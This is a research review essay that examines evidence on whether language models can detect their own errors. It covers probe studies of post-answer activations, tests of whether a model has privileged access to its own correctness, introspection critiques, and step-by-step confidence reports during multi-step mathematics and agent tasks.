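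These two results don't exclude the possibility that the line break holds only a copy of the answer, but swapping activations between questions gives evidence against it. When Kumaran and colleagues inserted a line-break activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell by more than when the donor was another high-confidence question. The opposite swap raised the stated confidence. They matched donors and recipients on length, and the effect peaked at layer 26. If the activation were only a copy of another answer, it should have disrupted the model equally whatever the donor's confidence. The swaps cannot rule out that the activation holds something that usually accompanies confidence, such as how familiar a topic is.

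To trace the route, Kumaran and colleagues used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and blocked attention in windows of 12 layers. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed the digit in about 20% of 500 trials, with the largest effect at layers 22 to 28. Blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed it in about 21%, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and the answer changed it in about 10%, no more than a control did. Information therefore appears to pass from the answer to the line break, and then to the final colon.

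The results were less clear with the longer prompt. Blocking the direct link from the line break to the final colon had no effect, probably because more than a hundred instruction tokens between them can pass the information on. Blocking every later token's access to the last answer token changed the stated class in 50% of trials. This fell to 20% when the line break alone kept its access, so the line break can relay much of the relevant information. But blocking every later token's access to the line break also changed the class in only about 20% of trials. Information from the answer may also reach the instruction tokens directly, and the model may evaluate it after the request. Kumaran and colleagues accept that several mechanisms may contribute but regard cached retrieval as the dominant one, which is a stronger claim than a 24% recovery can support.

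The patching and swap results also held in Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral AI. Ablating the line break partly disrupted stated confidence in Gemma but changed nothing in Magistral. Probes found similar information throughout Magistral's written reasoning, especially in the last token, so the model could probably get it from other tokens.

### What the answer probabilities leave out

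Steering, patching and ablation at the line break changed the model's stated confidence. The same interventions had no effect at the colon just before the answer, where the network computes the first answer token's probabilities. If stated confidence were a readout of those probabilities, intervening at the colon should have changed it.

Kumaran and colleagues take this null result as support for a second-order account. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because the answer is already in the prompt when the model rates it. The network no longer needs the colon to produce the answer, and later positions can recompute how well the answer follows from the question. A signal recomputed this way could still be first-order in content.

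The researchers also measured how much of the variation in stated confidence the log-probabilities explain. They used six summaries: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance over the answer's tokens, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together these explained 10% of the variance. Adding the post-answer activation at layer 40 explained a further 38%:

R²(unique) = R²(activation and log-probabilities) − R²(log-probabilities) = 0.38

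The appendix shows that 38% is the share of variance the activation explains beyond the six summaries, though the main text can be read as giving it as the activation's total. Together, the activation and the summaries explain about 48%. Even this may be too low, because a separate regression, with a differently chosen penalty on large weights, explained about 75% of the variance from the post-answer activation alone.

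The stated confidence is therefore much more than a linear readout of the answer's log-probabilities. However, the six summaries leave out the probabilities of rival tokens, so this result does not test the token-distribution claim. Some of the extra information also exists before the model answers. The activation at the colon before the answer explained about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, twice as much as the six summaries. That activation might reflect how familiar the question is, and an unfamiliar question would lower confidence in any answer to it.

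All these percentages concern Gemma's statements about its answers. Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes for correctness, but did not repeat the comparison with the six summaries for those probes.

### Predicting verdicts and corrections

In the April study, Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma's activation at the line break between its answer and the request to verify it. They trained separate probes to predict the verdict, whether Gemma would change its answer, and whether the change would make it correct. They compared each probe with the best combination of behavioural measures. For the verdict, these measures were the log-probability, the stated confidence and, where it varied, whether the answer was correct. For the other two predictions, they used the strength of the verdict instead of correctness.

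| What the probe predicts | Answers | Behavioural measures (AUROC) | Post-answer activation, layer 30 (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Verdict, wrong answers | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Change of answer, wrong answers | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Success of the correction, changed wrong answers | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

Gemma's verdict is thus largely determined before the request for one appears in its input. A classifier that saw only the words and lengths of the question and answer reached only 0.564, so these surface features do not explain the result. The activation also contains information that the verdict lacks. Among the wrong answers that Gemma had confirmed, the probe predicted which ones Gemma would later change with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for predictions from behaviour.

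For verdicts on wrong answers, the paper reports 0.892 in one place and 0.958 in others. Two appendix tables give 0.958 for the 1,764 wrong trivia answers, and one labels it cross-validated. The 0.892 appears only with a plot of the probe's scores for wrong answers. It may come from a probe trained on all answers and then applied to the wrong ones, while the 0.958 may come from a probe trained only on wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues do not state this, and it cannot be confirmed from the tables. Both figures are far above the 0.703 for stated confidence, which is listed in the same table as the 0.958.

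A probe can predict verdicts well without being good at detecting errors. This probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict (the difference between the log-probabilities of Y and N), 0.60 with stated confidence, 0.46 with correctness and 0.21 with the answer log-probability. Gemma's hit and false-alarm rates imply a correlation of about 0.44 between its yes-or-no verdict and correctness, so the probe's 0.46 is hardly any better.

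### How a signal can be sufficient but not necessary

Kumaran and colleagues then intervened on Gemma as it processed 1,000 trivia questions. Its sensitivity was 1.17 before the intervention and fell to 0.09 when they replaced the answer's tokens with averages. Restoring the post-answer activation at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. Restoring the last answer token at layer 15, or the last token of the prompt at layer 35, recovered all of it. A probe could also predict the verdict from the token after the line break, but restoring that token had no effect, so the model doesn't appear to use the information there.

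Ablating the post-answer position alone changed d′ by at most 0.062 at any layer. This result and the patching result can both hold, because patching repairs one copy of the signal in a network where every copy is damaged, while ablation damages one copy in an intact network. If the last answer token and the line break both carry the evaluation, and later positions can get it from either, repairing the line break restores the verdict and damaging it alone makes no difference.

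To test this explanation, Kumaran and colleagues ablated the last answer token and the line break together. At layer 27, this left a d′ of 0.31, compared with 0.82 when they ablated the last answer token alone. The line break therefore matters when the last answer token is ablated. The test is partly confounded, because the last answer token also holds part of the answer that the model would be verifying.

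The extra damage from ablating both positions appeared only at layers 25 to 29. By layer 30, where restoring the line break worked best, even ablating both had little effect, so other positions must have received copies of the signal by then. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern. Patching the line break recovered about 70%, ablating it had almost no effect, and ablating both positions at layer 15 of 28 did additional damage (0.45 against 0.93). The line break is therefore a convenient place for developers to read the signal, though ablating it alone does little to suppress it.

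### Correctness or commitment

The experiments so far show that the post-answer activation influences what the model says about its answer. In June, Kumaran tested whether this activation contains more information about the answer's correctness or about the model's later decision whether to abstain. He recorded Gemma 4 31B's post-answer activations on multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA, before the model learned that it could abstain, and trained one probe to predict each. The decision probe reached an AUROC of about 0.94 at layer 38, while the correctness probe levelled off at about 0.66.

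Kumaran also compared how well each probe's score separated the two groups it was meant to distinguish. The later decision accounted for 49% of the variance in the decision probe's score (partial η², which allows for the other factors), while correctness accounted for about 6% of the variance in the correctness probe's score. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 58% and 3%. He found that the two components lie along nearly orthogonal directions in Gemma 4, and that steering along a direction specific to verbal confidence changed how often the model abstained.

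The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 does not by itself show that the activation represents commitment. As with stated confidence, if a model abstained whenever its estimate of being right fell below a threshold, its decisions would be easier to predict than its errors.

Orthogonal directions do not show that decision and correctness are separate either, because they can carry correlated information. Suppose two numbers in an activation have a correlation of 0.9. If one probe reads the first and another reads the second, their directions are at right angles, but their scores still have a correlation of 0.9. To show separation, we need to know how the scores vary together, not only the angle between the directions.

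The comparison with log-probabilities is stronger evidence against a hidden error signal. The correctness probe did about as well as stated confidence and log-probability combined, and Gemma 4's calibrated log-probability alone had also reached 0.66 on these questions. The decision probe beat the combined measures by about 0.12. On these questions, then, a linear probe finds a good deal of information in the post-answer activation about what the model will do, but no more about its errors than the option probabilities provide. A more flexible probe might find more, and log-probability works best on multiple-choice questions.

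### Lu's test of answers on which verdict and truth disagree

A model's judgement of its own answers is usually right, so a probe trained to detect correct answers might instead be detecting answers the model judges correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates the two by sorting answers into four groups, according to whether each answer is correct and whether the model judges it correct.

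| | Model confirms the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

In cells B and C, the verdict is wrong. A direction in the activations that reflects correctness should score B higher than C, and one that reflects the verdict should score C higher than B.

Lu tested four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Each model answered every question eight times at temperature 1. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, chose one of each at random, and asked the model in a separate prompt whether it believed the answer was correct. Both verdicts had to be confident, meaning that the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. This left between 249 and 2,146 conflicting answers for each model and subject. Lu took the activations from the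 last token of the answer, one position before the line break in Kumaran and colleagues' prompts.

With μ for the average activation in a cell, Lu defines two directions:

verdict direction = ½ · [(μA − μB) + (μC − μD)]

correctness direction = ½ · [(μA − μC) + (μB − μD)]

The first averages the difference between confirmed and rejected answers, holding correctness fixed. The second averages the difference between right and wrong answers, holding the verdict fixed. Their sum is μA − μD, the difference between confirmed right answers and rejected wrong ones, which differ in both correctness and verdict.

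Lu first tried an ordinary correctness direction, the average for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, computed without the model's verdicts. When Lu fitted it on one subject and applied it to the other, it ranked wrong answers the model had confirmed above right answers the model had rejected in all eight comparisons, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. Although the probe was trained only on correctness, its scores tended to match the model's verdict when the verdict was wrong.

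The next table gives the results for the separated directions on conflicting answers. A score above 0.5 means that C ranks above B for the verdict direction, and that B ranks above C for the correctness direction.

| Test | Comparisons | Verdict direction (AUROC) | Correctness direction (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions on the same subject | 8 | 0.649–0.915 | 0.219–0.483 in seven, above 0.5 in one |
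| From mathematics to films, or the reverse | 8 | 0.572–0.928 | 0.167–0.441 |
| From either subject to MMLU or TruthfulQA | 16 | 0.544–0.823 | 0.206–0.487 |

MMLU consists of four-option exam questions. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Lu used a two-option version. For these tests, Lu inserted each option as the model's answer and fitted nothing on the new questions. The correctness direction succeeded only for Llama 3.1 8B on new mathematics problems. Between mathematics and films, the verdict direction kept its advantage in every comparison after Lu adjusted for the answer's log-probability and length, and random directions did not reproduce the pattern.

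Kumaran and colleagues had found a partly similar result for verdicts, with strong transfer in only one direction. A verdict probe trained on MNLI's sentence pairs scored 0.934 on trivia, close to the 0.986 of a probe trained on trivia. But the trivia probe scored only 0.587 on MNLI.

Lu rightly concludes that a probe's success on a new subject does not show that it measures correctness, but a signal that does estimate correctness could also produce the scores below 0.5. Suppose the activation contains a single fallible estimate of correctness, and the model confirms an answer whenever that estimate is above zero. The average estimate might be 1.2 for right answers the model confirms (cell A), −0.8 for right answers it rejects (B), 0.8 for wrong answers it confirms (C) and −1.2 for wrong answers it rejects (D). Right answers have the higher average among both confirmed and rejected answers,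 so the estimate contains information about errors beyond the verdict. Lu's formulas give 2.0 for the verdict direction and 0.4 for the correctness direction. Both values are positive, so both directions rank C above B. The correctness direction would therefore fail the conflict test even though the signal is an estimate of correctness.

The conflict test selects cases where the model's judgement was wrong, so any signal behind that judgement will do badly on them. Lu accepts that the verdict signal may reflect correctness monitoring as well as endorsement or commitment. The results count against a second linear signal for correctness that carries over between subjects and is strong enough to override the model's verdict. A developer would need such a signal to catch errors that the model confidently endorses. Lu's sample includes only confident verdicts on questions that the model sometimes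 gets right, so the results don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

### Whether predicting a successful correction shows knowledge

Kumaran and colleagues argue that the post-answer signal does more than anticipate the model's verdict. Their probe also predicted which corrections would succeed, while the behavioural measures did no better than chance. Since a correction succeeds only if the new answer is right, they infer that the evaluation must draw on what the model knows.

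The effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance. We estimate a standard error of about 0.02 for the AUROC of 0.614, based on 856 changed answers, about a third of them successful. If the scores are normally distributed, about 41% of the corrections would succeed in the half that the probe ranks higher and about 26% in the other half. The result was slightly stronger in Qwen, where the probe's AUROC on 741 answers was 0.679, compared with 0.575 for behaviour.

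On MNLI the AUROC was 0.862, and prediction from behaviour was again near chance. But an error on MNLI leaves only two other labels, and about 90% of the corrections succeeded, so the AUROC depends on roughly 70 failures. The probes for successful corrections did not transfer between trivia and MNLI, with AUROCs of 0.547 and 0.477. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to the tasks requiring different knowledge. The lack of transfer also means that they have not found a general signal of whether a model can correct its error.

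A simpler explanation is that the probe detects easier questions. Gemma is more likely to get the right answer on a second attempt if the question is about a well-known person, however it evaluates its first answer. Kumaran and colleagues tried to rule this out by adding P(IK), estimated from 20 sampled answers, to the behavioural measures. Adding the probe still improved the prediction of whether the second answer was right, from 0.915 to 0.934.

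That control does not appear to cover the 856 changed answers. A baseline of 0.915 would be surprising in a group where the behavioural measures score 0.475. It is much easier to reach over all questions, where most second answers are right first answers that Gemma kept. Kumaran and colleagues call prediction on the full set trivial for this reason. They also report that the directions of the verdict probe and the P(IK) probe are almost orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.007. Two random directions in Gemma's 5,376 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in size, so the directions are unrelated. But the two probes' scores could still vary together, and the comparison does not include the probe for successful corrections.

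The experiment with supplied wrong answers has the same problem. The probe predicted successful corrections with AUROCs of 0.813 to 0.859, depending on the type of wrong answer. Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly on its own, and a probe that detected those questions would also predict when Gemma could replace a wrong answer with the right one. The comparison's behavioural measures did not include whether Gemma's own first answer had been right.

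A probe that detects only easy questions would still measure something about the model's knowledge, but it would not show that the network evaluated this particular answer and found a better one. To test that stronger claim, Kumaran and colleagues could add P(IK) to the baseline for the 856 changed answers alone. They could also show Gemma two wrong answers to the same question, which would hold the question's difficulty constant, and check whether the probe predicts which of them Gemma will correct.

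## Whether a model knows more about its errors than another model does

A model has privileged access to its errors if it has information about its own correctness that another model could not obtain from the same text. Questions about well-known people are easy for most models, so a probe that only picks out easy questions might work just as well on another model's activations. Such a probe would help a developer find errors, but it wouldn't show that the model has privileged access to them.

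### A useful signal and a private one

Suppose a small model answers 200 questions and gets 100 wrong. When asked to check its answers, it rejects 40 of the errors. A stronger model, given the same questions and answers, rejects 70 of them because it has more knowledge, even without access to the small model's activations or probabilities. The small model's verdicts are useful, but nothing so far suggests that they contain information the stronger model lacks.

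The stronger model's better score doesn't prove the opposite either. We need to check whether the small model's verdicts still help once we know the stronger model's. Suppose the stronger model accepts 30 errors and 90 right answers, so 25% of the answers it accepts are wrong. If the small model rejects 10 of those errors and 9 of those right answers, an answer it rejects has a 53% chance of being wrong, so its verdict adds information. If it rejects 3 of the errors and 9 of the right answers, the chance stays at 25% and its verdict adds nothing, even if it rejects 40 errors overall.

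The result also depends on what the outsider is allowed to do. If it can ask the small model the same question a hundred times, it can measure how consistent the answers are, which it cannot do from a single answer.

### Qwen and Llama as judges of each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this thought experiment in *Generalized Correctness Models*, first released in 2025. They collected free-form answers to MMLU exam questions from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, and a judge model with access to the correct answers marked them. They then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 marked examples to predict whether an answer was correct, once for its own answers and once for the other model's, and tested these predictors on about 3,500 further questions. One version of the predictor was given the question and the full answer, while the other was given only the question and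 predicted whether the answering model would get it right, which is a trained form of P(IK).

| Predictor | Model being predicted | Question only (AUROC) | Question and answer (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen judged Llama's answers much more accurately than Llama did when the answers were shown. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of the MMLU questions right and Llama gets 78.3%. That knowledge is less useful when the answer is hidden. Qwen then predicted Llama's correctness with 78.2% accuracy, and Llama predicted its own with 77.6%. Qwen predicted its own correctness with 83.1% accuracy, and Llama predicted Qwen's with 82.8%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models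 have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

The accuracies without the answer are weak evidence, because a predictor that always said "correct" would do at least as well (78.3% and 83.5%). The AUROCs are more informative. Averaged over the two models, self-prediction scored 0.755 and prediction of the other model scored 0.743. Each model appears once as predictor and once as target in both averages, so differences in ability largely cancel out. The advantage of about 0.012 is close to our estimated standard error of roughly 0.01 for a test of this size. Two similar comparisons between smaller models give advantages of 0.009 and 0.005. If models have private information about which questions they will get right, this method detects very little of it.

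The results without fine-tuning support the same conclusion. Five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters predicted their own correctness with an average AUROC of 0.685 and each other's with an average of 0.694. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five.

Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including its own. It predicted its own correctness better than it had after training on its own record alone (0.867 against 0.835). On Llama3-70B's answers it reached 0.849, while Llama's own P(True) reached only 0.584, although that comparison is uneven because P(True) involved no training. In a version that showed only the chosen option, removing the answering model's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so most of what the predictor had learned applied to any model.

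Two features of the design could have hidden a model's private information about its errors. The answers averaged 198 tokens and some contained written reasoning, so outside predictors may have been able to read the model's doubts in the text. Xiao and colleagues also compared the predictors' scores separately, without testing whether a model's self-prediction adds information to an outside predictor's.

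### How agreement between models can hide private knowledge

In April 2026, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argued that earlier tests had missed private knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Their probes read the activation at the last token of the question, before any answer, and predicted whether a given model would answer correctly. A self-probe reads that model's own activations. An external probe reads another model's activations on the same question, but learns from the same labels. The measure of private knowledge is

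premium gap = AUROC(self-probe) − AUROC(best external probe)

On average, two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. This overlap helps an external probe, which predicts one model's success using another model's signal. Suppose that each model has a private signal that correctly predicts its own success 75% of the time. On 1,000 factual questions, the self-probe is right 750 times. The external probe has only the other model's signal, which is right on 600 of the 800 questions where the two models agree and on 50 of the 200 where they disagree. The total is 650, so the external probe does nearly as well without private information about the model it is predicting. Slightly better estimates of which questions are difficult could close the remaining gap.

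Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only where the two models disagreed. In the example, the self-probe would be right on 150 of those 200 questions and the external probe on 50. They did not retrain the probes on the disagreements, because an external probe could then learn to reverse the other model's signal.

On the full factual sets, the gap ranged from −0.012 to +0.021, and only Gemma had a clear advantage in predicting itself. On the disagreements, the gap was positive and statistically significant for all three models on all three sets. After the researchers added the larger Qwen 3 32B as a possible outsider, the gaps ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine remained significant. Qwen 3 32B itself had gaps of 0.022 and 0.015 on two of the sets and none on the third.

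The paper's summary figure of about 5% appears to be the share of the possible improvement that the self-probe achieves:

share = (self − external) / (1 − external)

We can use this formula to calculate the AUROCs behind the gaps. For Gemma on the trivia disagreements, a gap of 0.034 and a share of 6.8% imply about 0.50 for the external probe and 0.53 for the self-probe. On the full trivia set, the same calculation gives about 0.73 and 0.75, so another model's activations predict whether Gemma will answer correctly almost as well as Gemma's own do.

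The test is also biased towards the self-probe. When the two models disagree, an external probe that has learned to predict the other model's success will tend to do worse than chance, so a gap can appear even if the self-probe only performs at chance. This may have happened with Llama on trivia, where the figures imply scores of about 0.49 for the external probe and 0.50 for the self-probe. Ashuach and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't merely reflect harder questions, because those should affect both probes equally and the external probes' performance fell much more. But it would also fall more if the external probes were predicting the other model's success.

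The averages include early layers, where the gap was near zero. The gap became reliably positive from about layers 10 to 15 and grew with depth, which fits the idea that each model retrieves facts in its own way. At the best layers, the gaps ranged from 0.030 to 0.081, with implied AUROCs of about 0.53 to 0.59 for the self-probes. The models therefore probably have a little private knowledge of whether they answer factual questions correctly.

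Much of the rest seems to be familiarity with the topic. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced each factual question with a list of its names and nouns, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over chance.

Self-probes had no advantage in mathematics. On MATH, which contains competition problems, they did slightly worse than the best external probes (by 0.004 to 0.011), even on problems where the models disagreed. On GSM1K, which contains school-level word problems, external probes did better at most layers, though each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a mathematics problem's difficulty lies in its structure, which any model can detect.

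That explanation is plausible, but the probes used only activations from the end of the question. The models could then write up to 2,048 tokens of working, and those activations cannot reflect a mistake made along the way. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can predict its own errors better than another model can, not whether it can better recognise an error it has already made. A natural next step would be to repeat it at the post-answer position that Kumaran and colleagues used.

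### Surface cues in tests of introspection

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested whether models can report on their own states. They compared models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cautions that such a conclusion rests on null results, and that a better prompt or a more sensitive measure might find an effect. If the result also holds for factual answers, a model's stated confidence is unlikely to be a direct reading of its token probabilities, though it could still contain other information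 about errors.

Positive results can be misleading for a different reason. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report on their hidden states. In one, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, a model has learned that the capital of France is Paris but receives a text that gives it as Rome. The experimenters use the model's activations to measure how strongly it holds each belief, sort the measurements into three classes, and ask the model to predict the class after showing it 30 examples.

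Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that saw only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and not the rest of the prompt or any later layer. Llama 3 70B had predicted the class of its belief in the false answer with 54% accuracy, and the classifier reached 55%. Gemma 3 27B had reached 42%, and the classifier reached 50%. The classifier probably had more examples to learn from, because the researchers trained it on half of a set of 900. Even so, the models could have succeeded without looking at their own states, perhaps by relying on how common the names are.

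Singh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict labels derived from its own activations as it read sentences about right and wrong conduct. When Singh's group derived the labels from an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

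Neither experiment measures whether an answer is correct, but the same cues could affect error detection. A model may rate "Cambridge" as likely wrong because Babbage's name is rare in its training data, and a classifier given only the name could learn to predict an error for the same reason.

Singh and colleagues accept that models can sometimes have privileged access. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The first model may work out internally what it would say and then report the result. But a model could predict that it will say "Cambridge" without detecting that "Cambridge" is wrong.

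### The Delegate Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) measures self-knowledge by what models choose to do. In the Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of questions so that the experimenter knows which ones it gets right. It then sees which of 50 other questions a teammate got right, as a guide to how good the teammate is. For each question in the game, the model either answers or passes it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right answers as possible for the team. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those to the teammate.

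Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025 (counting some twice, with and without written reasoning). They answered 447 graduate-level science questions from GPQA and 500 factual questions from SimpleQA, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form.

A model could also do well by passing on questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore used the partial correlation between a model's choice to answer (x) and its earlier correctness (y), which removes what both share with a control variable z:

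r(xy·z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

If choice and correctness have a correlation of 0.40, and each has a correlation of 0.50 with how easy the question looks, the partial correlation between choice and correctness, controlling for how easy the question looks, is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.20. Ackerman controlled for several such variables at once, including the topic, the length of the question and, for some models, the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

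The highest partial correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation left after the controls. Few models showed an effect on all four sets. How difficult a question looked often predicted whether a model delegated it at least as well as actual correctness did, and nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were misleading. For example, several models tended to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better member would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Newer models generally had higher correlations, so models released since the study may do better.

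A model can have self-knowledge and still score low in the game. Some models almost never delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the game, found that eight of 11 models improved their accuracy on GPQA but only two did on SimpleQA, and attributed the difference partly to models that delegated too much or too little.

The positive correlations don't establish privileged access either. The controls cover what makes a question look hard to people, but a question can also be hard for language models in general. Models often succeed and fail on the same questions, so this shared difficulty could account for much of the 0.3 correlation. Ackerman gave every model the same baseline questions, so adding the other models' results as a control would be a simple way to test this.

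On multiple-choice questions, Ackerman also compared the models' choices with the entropy of their earlier answer probabilities, where these were available. Most of these models showed a significant partial correlation, the highest being nearly 0.5. This suggests that they act on something related to their own uncertainty. But the entropy is calculated from the answer probabilities, so the result doesn't show that the models know anything about their errors beyond what those probabilities contain.

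Information about a model's own consistency can also mislead it. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a Qwen 2.5 7B model trained to score how likely it is to know an answer. On 1,149 trivia questions, all 16 of the model's sampled answers were wrong. Among these, its score averaged 0.41 when it gave many different answers and 0.81 on the 31 questions where it nearly always gave the same one. A reader of a single answer could not see this consistency, so the score reflects something private about the model, but on these questions that information made the model more confident in the errors it repeated most.

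### Does self-monitoring need privileged access?

One can argue that self-monitoring is pointless unless a model has information about its errors that an outside model lacks. A monitor is useful only if it catches errors that would otherwise be missed, and a capable outside model can catch any error that is visible in the text. The outside model can also be stronger than the model it checks, and it is not biased toward an answer it gave earlier. The result for Qwen and Llama supports this view, since Qwen checked Llama's answers more reliably than Llama did.

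Even if an outside model could detect Gemma 3 27B's errors equally well, a linear probe on Gemma's own activations may still be worth using, because it needs far less computation and can give its result sooner. A network performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads, so an outside model with 8 billion parameters needs about 3 trillion operations to read a 200-token answer. The probe needs about 11,000, because Gemma has already computed the post-answer activation that the probe reads. The probe's result is available as soon as Gemma has processed the line break after the answer. An outside model could keep up by reading along as Gemma writes, but it would have to run the whole time.

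The saving can be small. Xiao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter predictor took about an eighth of a second per answer, which adds little delay when checking one important answer but more when checking every step of a long task.

According to Singh and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald counts a model as introspecting only if it is more reliable about itself than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A small model can still meet this standard when a much larger one judges its answers better. It fails if a process that takes as little computation as a classifier on the input does equally well, as happened in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

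An outside model's low cost doesn't help with errors that both models make. If the outside model would also answer that Babbage was born in Cambridge, it will probably accept that answer, and only information it lacks could reveal the mistake. Such cases may be common. If two models each get 75% of questions right, and are both right or both wrong on 80%, then both are wrong on 15%. That is 60% of each model's errors, though the two won't always give the same wrong answer.

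The test on disagreements includes only questions that one of the two models got right, so it cannot show whether private knowledge helps with these errors. Ashuach and colleagues could instead take all the questions the outside model got wrong and check whether the first model's activations separate its own right answers from its errors. Because the outside model would be wrong on every question, its signal about its own correctness could neither substitute for the first model's signal nor predict the opposite of the first model's result.

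## Error detection in the middle of a multi-step task

Most of the experiments so far examine a finished answer to a single question. An agent that repairs software or books a flight may take dozens of steps, and it gains most from noticing a mistake soon after making it. Detecting an error while the work is still in progress is called in-situ monitoring.

### What changes while the work is unfinished

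Gemma could compare "Cambridge" with the question because its answer was complete. After the third step of a long calculation, the model has no final answer to check, so it has to judge whether the step follows from the earlier ones. If it misses a mistake, the later steps build on a wrong value. Those steps can still be valid on their own, so a model that checks only the latest step won't find the mistake.

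Agents' errors are also often wrong actions rather than false statements. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) describes an agent that was searching for a flight, selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem one step later and needed three more steps to get back to the airline's page. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) lists errors that models tend to overlook when they review agents' work, including choosing the wrong tool and repeating a failed action without changing the approach.

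In the middle of a task, a model can state its confidence in the latest step, in the whole path so far, or in final success. If cᵢ is the probability that step i is right given that all earlier steps are, the probability that the path is right after k steps is

gₖ = c₁ · c₂ · … · cₖ

Six steps at 95% each give a path confidence of 74%. Final success also depends on the steps still to come and on the chance of recovering from a mistake:

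P(success) = gₖ · P(success | path right) + (1 − gₖ) · P(success | path wrong)

Suppose a model partway through a task has a 0.80 probability of being on a right path, and it succeeds 90% of the time from a right path and 10% of the time from a wrong one. Its probability of success is then 0.74. Low confidence in success therefore doesn't show that a model has detected an error, because it may reflect only the risk of failure in later steps.

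### Confidence stated after every step

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tested self-monitoring during a task in four open-weight models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models solved mathematics problems in numbered steps. After each step, they stated their confidence in that step and in all the steps so far. Each model made eight attempts at each of 400 to 550 problems, for a total of 15,200 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each solution without seeing the confidence figures.

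Theron kept only the problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, so that an error did not just mean the problem was too hard for the model. This left 3,873 attempts, of which 2,017 contained an error. In 231 of those, the model still reached the right answer.

| Model | Attempts with an error | Step confidence at first error | Path confidence at first error | Path confidence fell by 10 points or more: wrong step / matched correct step | Within-position AUROC |
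|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 489 | 95.3% | 95.1% | 1.6% / 1.4% | 0.537 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 701 | 97.6% | 97.2% | 8.7% / 4.1% | 0.561 |
| Mistral-7B | 761 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 0.8% / 0.3% | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 66 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0% / 0% | 0.500 |

The AUROC measures how well path confidence separates steps before the first error from the erroneous step and later steps. Steps from the first error onward tend to come late, so the step number alone reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. Theron therefore compared only steps with the same number, which gives the within-position figures in the table.

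The models' stated confidences also don't combine as probabilities should. At the first error, Qwen's confidence in the path was 9.2 points higher than the product of its confidences in the steps. All four models gave nearly the same number for the path as for the latest step, so their stated uncertainty did not build up as the solution grew longer.

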